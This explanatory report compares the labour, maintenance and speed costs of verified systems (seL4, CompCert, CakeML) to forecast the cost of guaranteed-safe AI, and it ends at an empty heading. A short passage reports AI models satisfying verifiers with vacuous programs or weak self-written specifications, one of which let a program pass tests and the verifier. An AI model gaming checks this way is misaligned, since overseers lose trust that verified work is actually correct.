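# The historical cost of verified systems as a forecast for provably safe AI

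## What verification is, what it costs and what guaranteed-safe AI means

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written description of what it must do. Researchers first tried it in the 1970s on operating-system kernels (the parts of operating systems with unlimited access to the hardware), and later on compilers, chips and aircraft software. It has always been expensive, and until recently researchers had fully verified only small systems. In the 2020s a number of AI researchers proposed deploying advanced AI only with a similar mathematical guarantee of safety. Whether such AI could compete with AI that has no guarantee depends a good deal on what the guarantee costs, and the longest record of comparable costs comes from ordinary software and hardware.

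### A specification for sorting

A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a system must or must not do. A sorting function receives a list of integers and returns the same integers in increasing order, but writing its specification is harder than it looks. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (Heiser, 2025) builds the specification up in five conditions, where A is the input list, n is its length and R is the output.

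1. R is a list of integers.
2. R has length n.
3. R is in order: each element is at least as large as the one before it.
4. Every element of R occurs in A.
5. Every integer occurs exactly as often in R as in A.

A program that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, …, n − 1 meets the first three conditions. The fourth rules that program out but allows one that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. Only the fifth rules out this second program. It also makes the second and fourth conditions redundant, since two lists with the same counts have the same length and the same members.

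A tester runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Ten 32-bit integers can form 2³²⁰ different lists, so testing covers almost none of the cases even for lists this short. A proof covers all of them. Insertion sort, for example, takes the elements one at a time and inserts each into its place in a list already in order. Inserting x into an ordered list keeps the list ordered, raises the count of x by one and leaves every other count unchanged. The empty list is in order, so by induction on length, conditions 3 and 5 hold for every input. This establishes functional correctness, which means that the program does everything its specification requires rather than merely avoiding crashes.

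The clearest evidence of what verification achieves in practice comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved functionally correct in *seL4*. In more than 15 years of use since, the seL4 project has found no functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. It has found defects in every class of code and assumption outside the proof, including boot code, assumptions about the hardware and compiler, and mature but unverified versions of the kernel. These are the project's own reports, but the comparison is within one codebase, so better programmers alone cannot easily explain the difference.

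A proof cannot repair a bad specification. Klein and colleagues concede that a verified program has exactly the bugs its specification has. They reply that seL4's specification is easier to reason about than the C code because it is a third the size and uses simpler concepts. This helps only if someone reads the specification carefully.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a case similar to the sorting example. The specification should have described sorting a list and removing duplicates. Instead, it required the result to be in order and, for every x, that x be in the result exactly when x is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. An AI model wrote a program that always returns the empty list. This program satisfies the specification because an empty list is in order and both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every x.

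Models also write weak specifications of their own. In one *VeriContest* (2026) task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that passed every functional test and the verifier, but its specification required only that the output have two elements. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a subtler error, in which GPT-5.3 Codex should have required that paired numbers share no common factor but required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

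### Proof tools, refinement and the trusted base

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4 or Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof someone writes in it. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term for tools whose proofs a small checking program can verify; researchers once wrote such a checker in fewer than 2,700 lines. The proof can be as complex as the problem requires, but someone has to supply it. An automated solver searches for a proof without step-by-step guidance. In tools built on solvers, such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes conditions beside the code, including facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and the solver tries to prove that they hold.

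Solvers save labour when they work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent most of the past decade on software testing, explains that they are also brittle. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can break a proof that used to work, and engineers on one Amazon Web Services project found that this problem grew with their codebase until it delayed deployments. Many proof assistants can call solvers for routine steps and then check the result themselves, so the two families overlap.

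The small checker has become more important now that AI writes proofs. Donaldson points out that nobody has to trust a language model's proof, because the checker will reject a wrong one, so a bad attempt can only waste time and computing. The checker does not protect against a mistake in the specification.

Large proofs usually proceed by refinement, which means showing that a simpler, more abstract version of a system allows every behaviour of a more detailed version. For sorting customer records by date, the abstract version might be "return the records in date order", which leaves open the order of records that share a date, while the code picks a particular order. If B(C) is the set of behaviours of the code and B(A) is the set the abstract version allows, the proof establishes that B(C) ⊆ B(A), so anything true of every behaviour in B(A) is also true of every behaviour of the code.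 Klein and colleagues used two such steps, from an abstract specification to an executable one and from there to C. Some security properties do not carry over to the code in this way. For example, the code could leak a secret by using it to decide the order of records that share a date, even though B(A) allows every order it might choose.

Every proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the sorting function, this includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly.

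More proof can shrink the set of components that must be trusted. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for seL4, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, went further with xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, and proved their theorem about the compiled bytes. They still have to trust the proof checker and a mathematical model of the processor, memory and devices. They tested that model against an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, because they could not prove that it matched real machines. Some assumption about the physical world always remains, even if only that no cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

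### Four measures of overhead

Verification overhead is the extra cost of a verified system over a comparable unverified one. It has four parts that need to be considered separately. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and a kLOC is a thousand lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments.

| Measure | Unit |
|---|---|
| Effort to build the proof | Person-years per kLOC, or money per line |
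| Effort to keep it valid after a change | Person-years per change, or a share of the original proof effort |
| Loss of running speed | Time or processor cycles, against a comparable unverified system |
| Share of the system covered | Fraction of the code, and of the properties that matter, within the proof |

A project can improve on one of these by accepting a worse result on another. In the 1970s the UCLA Secure Unix team simplified its kernel to make proof feasible, which made the kernel run an order of magnitude slower, but the team still completed only a fifth of its proofs. Klein and colleagues finished their proofs for seL4 and kept its speed close to that of the fastest kernels in its family.

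By 2014, seL4's verified code for passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, against 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code. The gap remained because the optimisations kept changing with each generation of processor, and many added too little speed to justify proving the code again.

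The size of a code change is also a poor guide to the work of updating the proof. Small local optimisations to seL4 needed new proof roughly in proportion to their length. But one new feature that made up less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants, which are properties that every kernel operation must preserve.

The easiest way to understate the cost of verification is to limit its coverage. Leaving out the hard code lowers the cost per line, and so does proving less about the code that remains. For the same program, conditions 1 to 3 of the sorting specification are much easier to prove than all five. Cost per line is therefore a fair comparison between two projects only when their specifications are about equally demanding.

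The cost of a proof can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the cost of unverified work. Heiser (2016), in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, put seL4 at under $400 a line, only two to three times the cost of a comparable unverified kernel. Let U be the cost of building a system without proof and P the extra cost of the proof. The verified system then costs (U + P)/U = 1 + P/U times as much as the unverified one. If AI makes both programming and proving ten times cheaper, P falls tenfold but the ratio stays the same. The ratio falls only if P falls by a larger factor than U. Someone deciding whether a proof is affordable at all will care about P, while a company whose rival skips the proof has to worry about the ratio.

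### Guaranteed-safe AI and the inference under test

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals for AI systems that carry a checkable, quantitative guarantee of safety. Each proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. Weaker guarantees include an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

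Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantee. Whether and when it could compete with unverified frontier systems, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, depends partly on cost. A pessimist can argue from the record of verified software that AI with a proof will arrive late and be less competitive than AI without one. Full proofs of even small programs took years of expert labour and grew harder to maintain as the programs changed, and frontier AI is far larger than any verified kernel and changes faster. The pessimist infers the cost of proving AI safe from the cost of proving software correct, and that inference could fail in two places.

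AI may be reducing the effort that verification takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6, which was not designed with verification in mind, in 102 days with AI agents writing proofs under their direction. That includes the time to build their framework. The agents were poor at inventing suitable abstractions, so the researchers remained heavily involved in the design. Their theorem also doesn't cover whether the kernel will eventually respond or whether one program can learn another's secrets. Still, if results like this hold up on other systems, a forecast drawn from the older projects will greatly overestimate the effort that proofs require.

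The other weak point is the extrapolation from software to AI, which could err in the opposite direction. Engineers can define exactly what a kernel's instructions do, and its specification concerns the state of a machine. A neural network's behaviour comes from many learned numbers, and much of what people want from it concerns events outside the computer. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs and cannot check the outcomes that follow.

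The software that runs a language model is the part of an AI system that resembles a kernel, and Donaldson is working on proofs for it. Its specification is unusually clean because the next token (a word or piece of one) is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. Proving that the software computes this function correctly is hard but familiar work. The proof wouldn't show that the model is safe, since it would hold equally well for a model that gives dangerous advice.

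## seL4: the itemised cost of a verified kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few mechanisms that cannot work outside it. It shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may use. File systems, networking and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. A program asks the kernel for a service through a system call, and with nearly every call it must present a capability, which is a token that identifies an object (a region of memory, say) and the rights its holder has over it.

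Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, developed the seL4 kernel and its correctness proof together from 2005 to 2009. They later published a breakdown of their effort, which few verification projects have done.

### The chain of proofs

The abstract specification, at the top of the chain, describes the effect of every system call, interrupt and memory fault using sets, lists and functions. Where several results would be correct, it allows all of them.

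The next layer down is the executable specification, which contains the data structures and algorithms of the real kernel. The developers wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They tested the design before writing any C by running real programs on the prototype with a simulated processor. They then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because Haskell programs depend on supporting software much larger than seL4. Nobody has to trust either translation, since the final theorem is about the C code.

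To prove a refinement step, the team related the states of the two versions. Let R(s, σ) mean that state s of the detailed version represents state σ of the abstract one. Whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can move from s to s′, the abstract version must be able to move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If the two versions start in related states, they stay related, so the detailed version can do only what the abstract one can do.

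About 80% of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification, went into invariants rather than matching the steps. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* reports more than 150 invariants. One concerns reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message. If a reply capability for a program exists anywhere in memory, that program must be waiting for a reply. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves this invariant, including operations that have nothing to do with messages.

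The next link runs from the C code to the binary, the machine code that the processor executes. A tool converts both into a common graph form, and two automated solvers check function by function that the machine code does only what the C allows. The team regards this check as slightly weaker than a proof done entirely in Isabelle, because it relies on the solvers and the conversion tool.

Finally, the team proved that the abstract specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (it cannot learn data without authorisation). Integrity carries over to the C code by refinement, so its proof took only 7.4 person-months. The team thought a direct proof on the code would have taken about ten times as much effort. Confidentiality carries over only if the specification leaves no choices open, so the team spent 18.5 person-months removing those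 choices and repairing the correctness proof, in addition to 20.4 person-months on the confidentiality proofs.

### The bill

| Work | What it included | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | Haskell prototype (2), C code (0.2) | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness | Reusable frameworks and tools (9), the two specifications (0.5), first refinement (8), second refinement (3) | 20.5 |
| Fast path | Proof of a hand-optimised route for common messages | 0.4 |
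| Security | Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Binary verification | Link from C to machine code | 2 |
| System configuration | A language for describing who holds which capabilities, and its link to the abstract specification | 2 |

These figures add up to about 31 person-years. The team counted the hours for the fast path, security and configuration week by week. The larger figures, including everything under functional correctness, are rough estimates that the team calls conservative.

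The 2014 paper adds the first two rows, 22.7 person-years, and arrives at $362 per line of code. It predicts that applying the same method to a new kernel would take 6 person-years for the proof, or 8 including the kernel itself, at $127 per line. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, gives the size of the 2009 kernel as 8,700 lines of C. At that size, the project took 2.6 person-years per thousand lines, and a repeat would take a predicted 0.9. The proof covered only 7,500 of those lines, so dividing by the verified lines alone raises the costs to roughly $420 and $150 per line.

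Dollar figures from different years are hard to compare, so person-years are the safer unit. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* put the cost at about $700 a line in 2010, for a total of 25 person-years. By 2014 the estimated cost per line had fallen by almost half but the estimated effort by only 9%, so the later paper must have assigned a much lower cost to a person-year or counted the lines differently.

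The paper's best-known conclusion is that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. This compares the predicted 8 person-years with the 4 given by a program that estimates development cost from code size. Two other possible baselines are the 2.2 person-years the team took to build seL4 and the roughly 6 that a group in Karlsruhe reported for Pistachio, an earlier kernel in the same family.

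| Cost of an unverified kernel | Verified kernel as built (22.7) | Predicted repeat (8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 person-years (seL4 before proof) | 10.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 person-years (estimate from code size) | 5.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 person-years (Pistachio) | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |

The 2.2 figure probably makes unverified work look better than it is, since the resulting kernel still had many bugs. But the values in the last column range from 1.3 to 3.6 entirely because the rows use different baselines for the same proof.

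### Why "20 person-years and 200,000 lines" misleads

People often summarise seL4 as 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for a kernel of under 10,000 lines. These figures are accurate for 2009, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much work another project would take.

Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into work a later project could reuse, such as a precise mathematical account of C. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, a figure Heiser still gives in 2026. But the 20 person-years exclude work on the kernel itself and all the security, binary and configuration proofs. An estimate for reproducing everything seL4 had by 2014 should start from 31 person-years and subtract the reusable work.

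The older total of 25 person-years, which included exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, has also caused confusion. A 2012 article claimed that development in this style costs about 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby (2015), a member of the NICTA team, wrote on the seL4 mailing list that this claim probably came from the 25 person-year total, and pointed readers to the 2014 accounting instead.

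The choice of figure matters most when people extrapolate. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the predicted 8 person-years but uses 20 to estimate the largest codebases that anyone could verify. Using 20 makes the estimated effort for every project in its table two and a half times as high as it would be with 8, before any assumption about how proofs grow with code size.

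The 200,000 lines of proof amount to about 27 for each verified line of C. A computer checks them, so nobody has to review them all, and their number is a poor measure of labour. The proofs had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014 and to well over a million by 2026, partly because they covered more properties and processors.

### What the proof found

Testing and student projects found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None of the 144 was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with those.

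The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The verification team could ask for these changes because the kernel's designers worked alongside them, and the 2014 paper calls this essential to finishing in the time available. A team verifying someone else's finished code could not ask for such changes.

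The 144 defects come to 19 per thousand verified lines, while Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three for ordinary software. seL4 had evidently not been through the testing that a commercial kernel gets before release, so testing might have caught some of the 90% of bugs that were found by proof. Some of the proof effort therefore seems to have replaced debugging that an unverified project would have had to do anyway.

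### The cost of changing a verified kernel

The 2014 paper offers a handful of cases rather than a general rule.

| Change | Extent | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | A day's design and programming | Under 0.25 person-months |
| Redesigned scheduling queue | Small edits to almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
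| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the Haskell prototype and added 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |

Reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify for their size because the kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. The kernel creates a reply capability in the middle of message passing and deletes it after one use. The team therefore had to prove the conditions for safe creation and deletion on many new paths through the code. On some of those paths the conditions did not hold, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

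Large additions can take less effort to re-verify relative to their size. The interrupt and memory features added far more code than reply capabilities did, but they left most existing invariants unchanged, and re-verification took about 32% of the effort already invested. A developer may not discover how many invariants a change disturbs until the proof fails. The proof partly offsets this effort by removing the need for implementation bug fixes in the code it covers.

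### Running speed

Programs on a microkernel communicate constantly, so the usual measure of its speed is the number of processor cycles it needs to deliver a short message. The team measured the following on one ARM board.

| Kernel | Cycles per one-way message |
|---|---|
| seL4 fast path in 2009, unverified | 224 |
| The same path after fixes for bugs found by proof | 259 |
| Verified fast path after further optimisation | 227 |
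| Best unverified seL4 version | 188 |
| OKL4 2.1, a commercial kernel with a hand-written assembly fast path | 206 |

In 2014 the verified version was 21% slower than the fastest unverified seL4 and 10% slower than OKL4. The original figure of 224 cycles was low in part because the code skipped checks that it needed.

Extending the proof to the binary slowed the kernel further. In 2014 the tool that checked the binary could handle the kernel only at a lower compiler optimisation setting, and even then it could not check the fast path or some hardware-specific functions. Ordinary message passing ran 15–17% slower at that setting. At the usual setting, the tool succeeded on 214 of 266 functions.

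The largest penalty was in worst-case interrupt latency. Real-time systems need a guaranteed limit on how long an urgent interrupt can wait. The team calculated a limit of 481 microseconds for seL4, although the longest delay it observed was 95. The same analysis gave 41 microseconds for QNX, a commercial real-time system, and the team estimated that seL4 could reach about 60 without verification. The eightfold gap between 481 and 60 exists because seL4 runs some long operations without stopping for interrupts. Allowing interrupts at more points would leave data structures half-updated, and each such point would require new invariants that the team expected to be hard to prove.

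### From 2014 to late 2026

In 2014 the proofs covered only 32-bit Arm processors. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* now also lists versions for 64-bit Arm, 64-bit RISC-V (an open processor design) and 64-bit x86, though not every version has every proof. Extending the proofs to 64-bit Arm took years. Heiser (2021) wrote in *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* that the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm was under way but still needed "a few person-years" of highly specialised labour and was not fully funded. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, has since finished it. Proofcraft added the last security proof, for confidentiality, in the second half of 2026, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

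The real-time extensions took longer still. They let a system cap each task's processor time so that critical and less critical software can share a machine. The extensions, which their designers published in 2018, changed much of the kernel. seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* describes one stage of the proof, which set up theorems for about 500 C functions and depended on a gift from a member company. In March 2026, Heiser still expected the work to finish in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof on RISC-V by July 2026, more than a year ahead of the third-quarter 2027 date in seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. The 64-bit Arm version is still in progress.

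Eight years passed between the publication of the extensions and their first full correctness proof. Some of that delay was due to a shortage of money rather than the difficulty of the proof. Anyone who needed the extensions in the meantime had to run them unverified. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the new proofs exposed some of the bugs fixed in that release.

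Guarantees can also lapse without any change to the kernel. The timing analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take. The team has returned to the problem on RISC-V, where open processor designs provide a new source of timing data (Sillitoe, 2026).

No proof yet covers seL4 running on several processor cores at once. The multicore version uses a single lock to let only one core run in the kernel at a time. Zhu, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that this lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and needs no lock inside the kernel. Its verification is under way with German government funding.

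Bugs still turn up in code outside the proofs. Version 16.0.0 fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on older Arm processors, where the 2014 proof had assumed that the kernel behaved correctly. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of unverified configurations and other code the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of the problems.

seL4 is in commercial use all the same. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024, and MEP has built it into a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground. It also runs in national security systems and has protected experimental drones. Heiser concedes that adoption has been hard for reasons unrelated to proof. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or drivers, and most successful products needed help from its creators or several graduates of their university.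 Newer operating systems built on seL4, such as UNSW's LionsOS, now supply many of the missing parts.

### The repeat that nobody ran

The seL4 team appears never to have tested its prediction that a second kernel would take 8 person-years. It kept extending the first one instead, which made sense for users. It is easy to believe that the team could have reused its tools, which had taken 9 person-years to develop. The rest of the predicted reduction, from 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof to 6, rests on the team's judgement of how much it had learned. Klein's 2010 version of the forecast, 10 or perhaps 8 person-years, also assumed that the same people would do the work.

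The estimate of 6 person-years for an entirely new kernel looks optimistic compared with the 64-bit Arm port. In 2021, the specialists had a finished proof to adapt and more than a decade of experience, yet they still had a few person-years of work left. The port wasn't a simple translation, though, because it also had to deal with hardware support for virtual machines.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 much faster, but they used AI agents, different tools and a different specification, so their result cannot show whether using the 2009 method a second time would have taken a third as much effort.

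## CompCert and CakeML: the cost of verified compilers

Researchers have verified a realistic compiler twice, whereas the seL4 team never verified a second kernel. A compiler translates the code programmers write into the machine code a processor runs. Researchers at the French institute INRIA began CompCert, a compiler for C, in about 2004. In 2012, a British and Australian team started CakeML, which compiles a language of the same name based on the functional language Standard ML. According to Kanabar (2023), these were still the only two general-purpose compilers with an end-to-end proof at the end of 2023.

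### What a compiler proof guarantees

A program's behaviour here means what an outside observer could notice: its inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something its language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. S ⇓ B means that the source program S can show behaviour B, and C ⇓ B means that the compiled program C can.

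It would be natural to require that S and C have exactly the same behaviours. In 2009 CompCert's lead developer, Xavier Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explained why this is too strict. The C language lets a compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. The compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and the error disappears with it. A workable theorem has to allow both:

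If S cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

This is refinement again, with the compiled program as the detailed version. CompCert's source and target languages are deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same behaviour), so Leroy could prove the theorem in an easier direction, by showing that any behaviour of S other than going wrong is also the behaviour of C.

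The theorem does not cover source programs with undefined behavior. It also applies only when the compiler produces code, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. People have to use ordinary testing to check whether CompCert accepts the programs they care about.

Compilers suit this kind of proof unusually well. The specification consists of definitions of the source and target languages and a short relation between them. A compiler team can start from a published language standard, whereas the seL4 team had to work out what its kernel should do. CompCert's definition of its source language is only 1,100 lines long. Leroy calls the possibility that this definition is wrong perhaps the most delicate remaining issue.

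A single correctness proof for the compiler also covers every program it compiles. If a programmer has proved that a source program S meets its own specification, the compiled program meets it too, with no further proof about the machine code.

The proof work can also be divided by compiler pass. CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, and if every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. Adding a pass between two existing languages doesn't require changes to the other proofs, whereas adding a small feature to seL4 could require changes to proofs throughout the kernel.

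CompCert avoids some of the hardest proofs by checking the output of unverified code. For example, one pass must fit a program's many temporary variables into the processor's few registers. CompCert treats this as a graph-colouring problem in which each variable is a node, each colour is a register or a place in memory, and an edge joins two variables that must keep separate values at the same time. Good colouring methods are difficult to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unverified one and checks its answer with a small verified program, which stops the compilation if two joined nodes share a colour. This approach works wherever an answer is easier to check than to find.

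### What CompCert cost

The version that Leroy described in 2009 contained 42,000 lines of Coq and took about 3 person-years.

| Part | Share | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler itself | 14% | About 6,000 |
| Definitions of the languages | 10% | About 4,000 |
| Correctness proof | 76% | About 32,000 |

CompCert has more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler code, compared with about 27 for each verified line of seL4. CompCert's 3 person-years include writing the compiler, so the fair comparison is with the 22.7 person-years for seL4 and its correctness proof. On that basis, CompCert took about 0.5 person-years per thousand lines of program, and seL4 took 2.6. Functional code like CompCert's is usually more compact than C, so the real gap is wider.

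Much of the difference comes from the choice of programming language. The seL4 team wrote its kernel in C and spent 9 person-years on frameworks and tools, including a mathematical account of C. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Coq's small functional language, so they could reason about the code directly, but they had to rewrite the standard algorithms without data structures that change in place. CompCert took up to twice as long as GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, to compile a program with basic optimisation.

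The 3 person-years exclude the parser, which reads the source text, and the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's output into a finished program. None of these had a proof in 2009. Leroy also gives no effort figure for an unverified compiler of the same design. The 3 person-years are therefore U + P, the effort for the program and its proof together, and the ratio P/U can't be calculated from them.

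As the compiler grew, *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) and lecture slides in the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* each reported a higher total.

| Date | Lines of Coq | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |
| 2018 | About 100,000 | 6 | About 17,000 |

The other figures are rounded so heavily that the small change in the last column doesn't show that proof was taking less effort. CompCert's developers seem to have worked at about the same rate in the second 3 person-years as in the first.

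The extra work mostly went into supporting more of C and verifying more of the compiler. The 2009 paper lists several parts of C that CompCert could not handle. According to CompCert's project news, the developers added these in stages: the goto statement in 2009, passing structures by value in 2012, 64-bit integers in 2013, functions with a variable number of arguments in 2014, and the most awkward form of the switch statement in 2022. They also added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015.

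### Running speed and random testing

Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on 17 programs. CompCert's code was 7% slower on average than GCC's at its first optimisation level and 12% slower at its second, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The test programs were home-made because the standard benchmarks used parts of C that CompCert lacked. GCC 4.0.1 dates from 2005, so CompCert may compare less well with current versions of GCC.

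Whether 12% counts as a loss depends on what CompCert replaces. Some makers of safety-critical software turn off all optimisations and inspect the resulting machine code by hand, and for them CompCert made programs faster. This is one of the few cases where a verified product has outperformed the unverified one its customers were using. The speedup helped CompCert get adopted for aircraft, most recently the ATR 42/72 in March 2026.

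The best evidence of what the proof achieved comes from attempts to break the compiler. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

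Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end, which reads and simplifies the source. One of them made a compiled test of whether −1 is at most 1 come out false. Two more bugs occurred because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated numbers that were too big, but the assembler caught them.

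Yang's team found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which optimises the program, after about six years of processor time. They found 49 in GCC's middle end and 75 in LLVM's. GCC and LLVM attempt many more optimisations, so they have more places to go wrong, and the test programs Csmith generated had no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers. But these limits do not easily explain why the team found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts and none in its verified middle end, since the same developers wrote both.

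The results also weaken the case for turning optimisations off to avoid compiler bugs. Yang and colleagues found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM even with no optimisation.

### CakeML and a compiler that compiles itself

CompCert's proof is about a program written in Coq. To get a compiler that runs, Coq translates this program into the language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns it into machine code. A mistake in either step could break CompCert without affecting the proof. CakeML closes this gap by bootstrapping, which means using the compiler to compile itself. It does so inside the proof assistant HOL4, in three steps:

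1. The developers define the compiler as a mathematical function. A tool translates the function into CakeML source code and proves that the source code computes the same function.
2. HOL4 works out the result of applying the compiler function to this source code. It does this by logical inference, so the result is a theorem: compile(source) = these bytes.
3. By the compiler's correctness theorem, the bytes behave as the source code does. The source code computes the compiler function, so the bytes are themselves a correct compiler.

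*CakeML* (Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, 2014) describes the first bootstrapping of a formally verified compiler, though the team still had to verify the last stage of translation separately. By 2019 the compiler could compile itself all the way to machine code (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, 2019). The translation took about 9 hours and the evaluation another 24 to 30. Each new pass adds to this time twice, because HOL4 has to compile the pass and also run it on the rest of the compiler. The developers still say in CakeML's code repository that a full build "requires significant resources". Some proofs now extend below the machine code into the processor (Myreen, *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, 2021).

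CakeML's labour is harder to estimate than CompCert's. Myreen (2019) names four people for the initial effort of 2012 to 2014. Four people working full-time for three years would have spent 12 person-years, and the true figure is probably well below that. They started with a translation tool, a model of the x86 processor and experience from an earlier verified Lisp system. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2017) listed a team of eight in *CakeML*, and CakeML's website now credits more than 50 people, many of whom made a single contribution.

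Tan and colleagues put the 2019 CakeML development at about 100,000 lines of HOL4. If each line took as long as a line of CompCert, the work would have taken 6 to 8 person-years. This is only a guess because the two proof assistants differ and the line count leaves out work the team threw away.

The discarded work was most of the first compiler's back end, the part that turns a checked program into machine code. Kumar and colleagues measured the first version on four small programs. The figures below give speed as a multiple of the speed of OCaml's slower, interpreted mode.

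| Program | CakeML in 2014 | Poly/ML | OCaml, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Quicksort | 0.6 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Queue | 0.4 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Binary tree | 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

CakeML was between 3.6 and 32 times slower than the faster of the two unverified compilers. The team had chosen its one low-level intermediate language partly to make the proof easy, but that language was poorly suited to almost every useful optimisation. They replaced it with a chain of 12 intermediate languages and verified the new back end from the source language down.

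The replacement was much faster. It came fairly close to the unverified compilers on small, purely functional programs, and was the fastest on two of them when every compiler had to allow integers of any size. It was still clearly slower on programs that modify arrays, partly because it never removed unnecessary bounds checks. The unverified compiler MLton was much faster on two programs dominated by very large integers. Tan and colleagues left out benchmarks that used features CakeML lacked, and rewrote some of the others in a style that CakeML optimises well.

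### The cost of a new pass or processor

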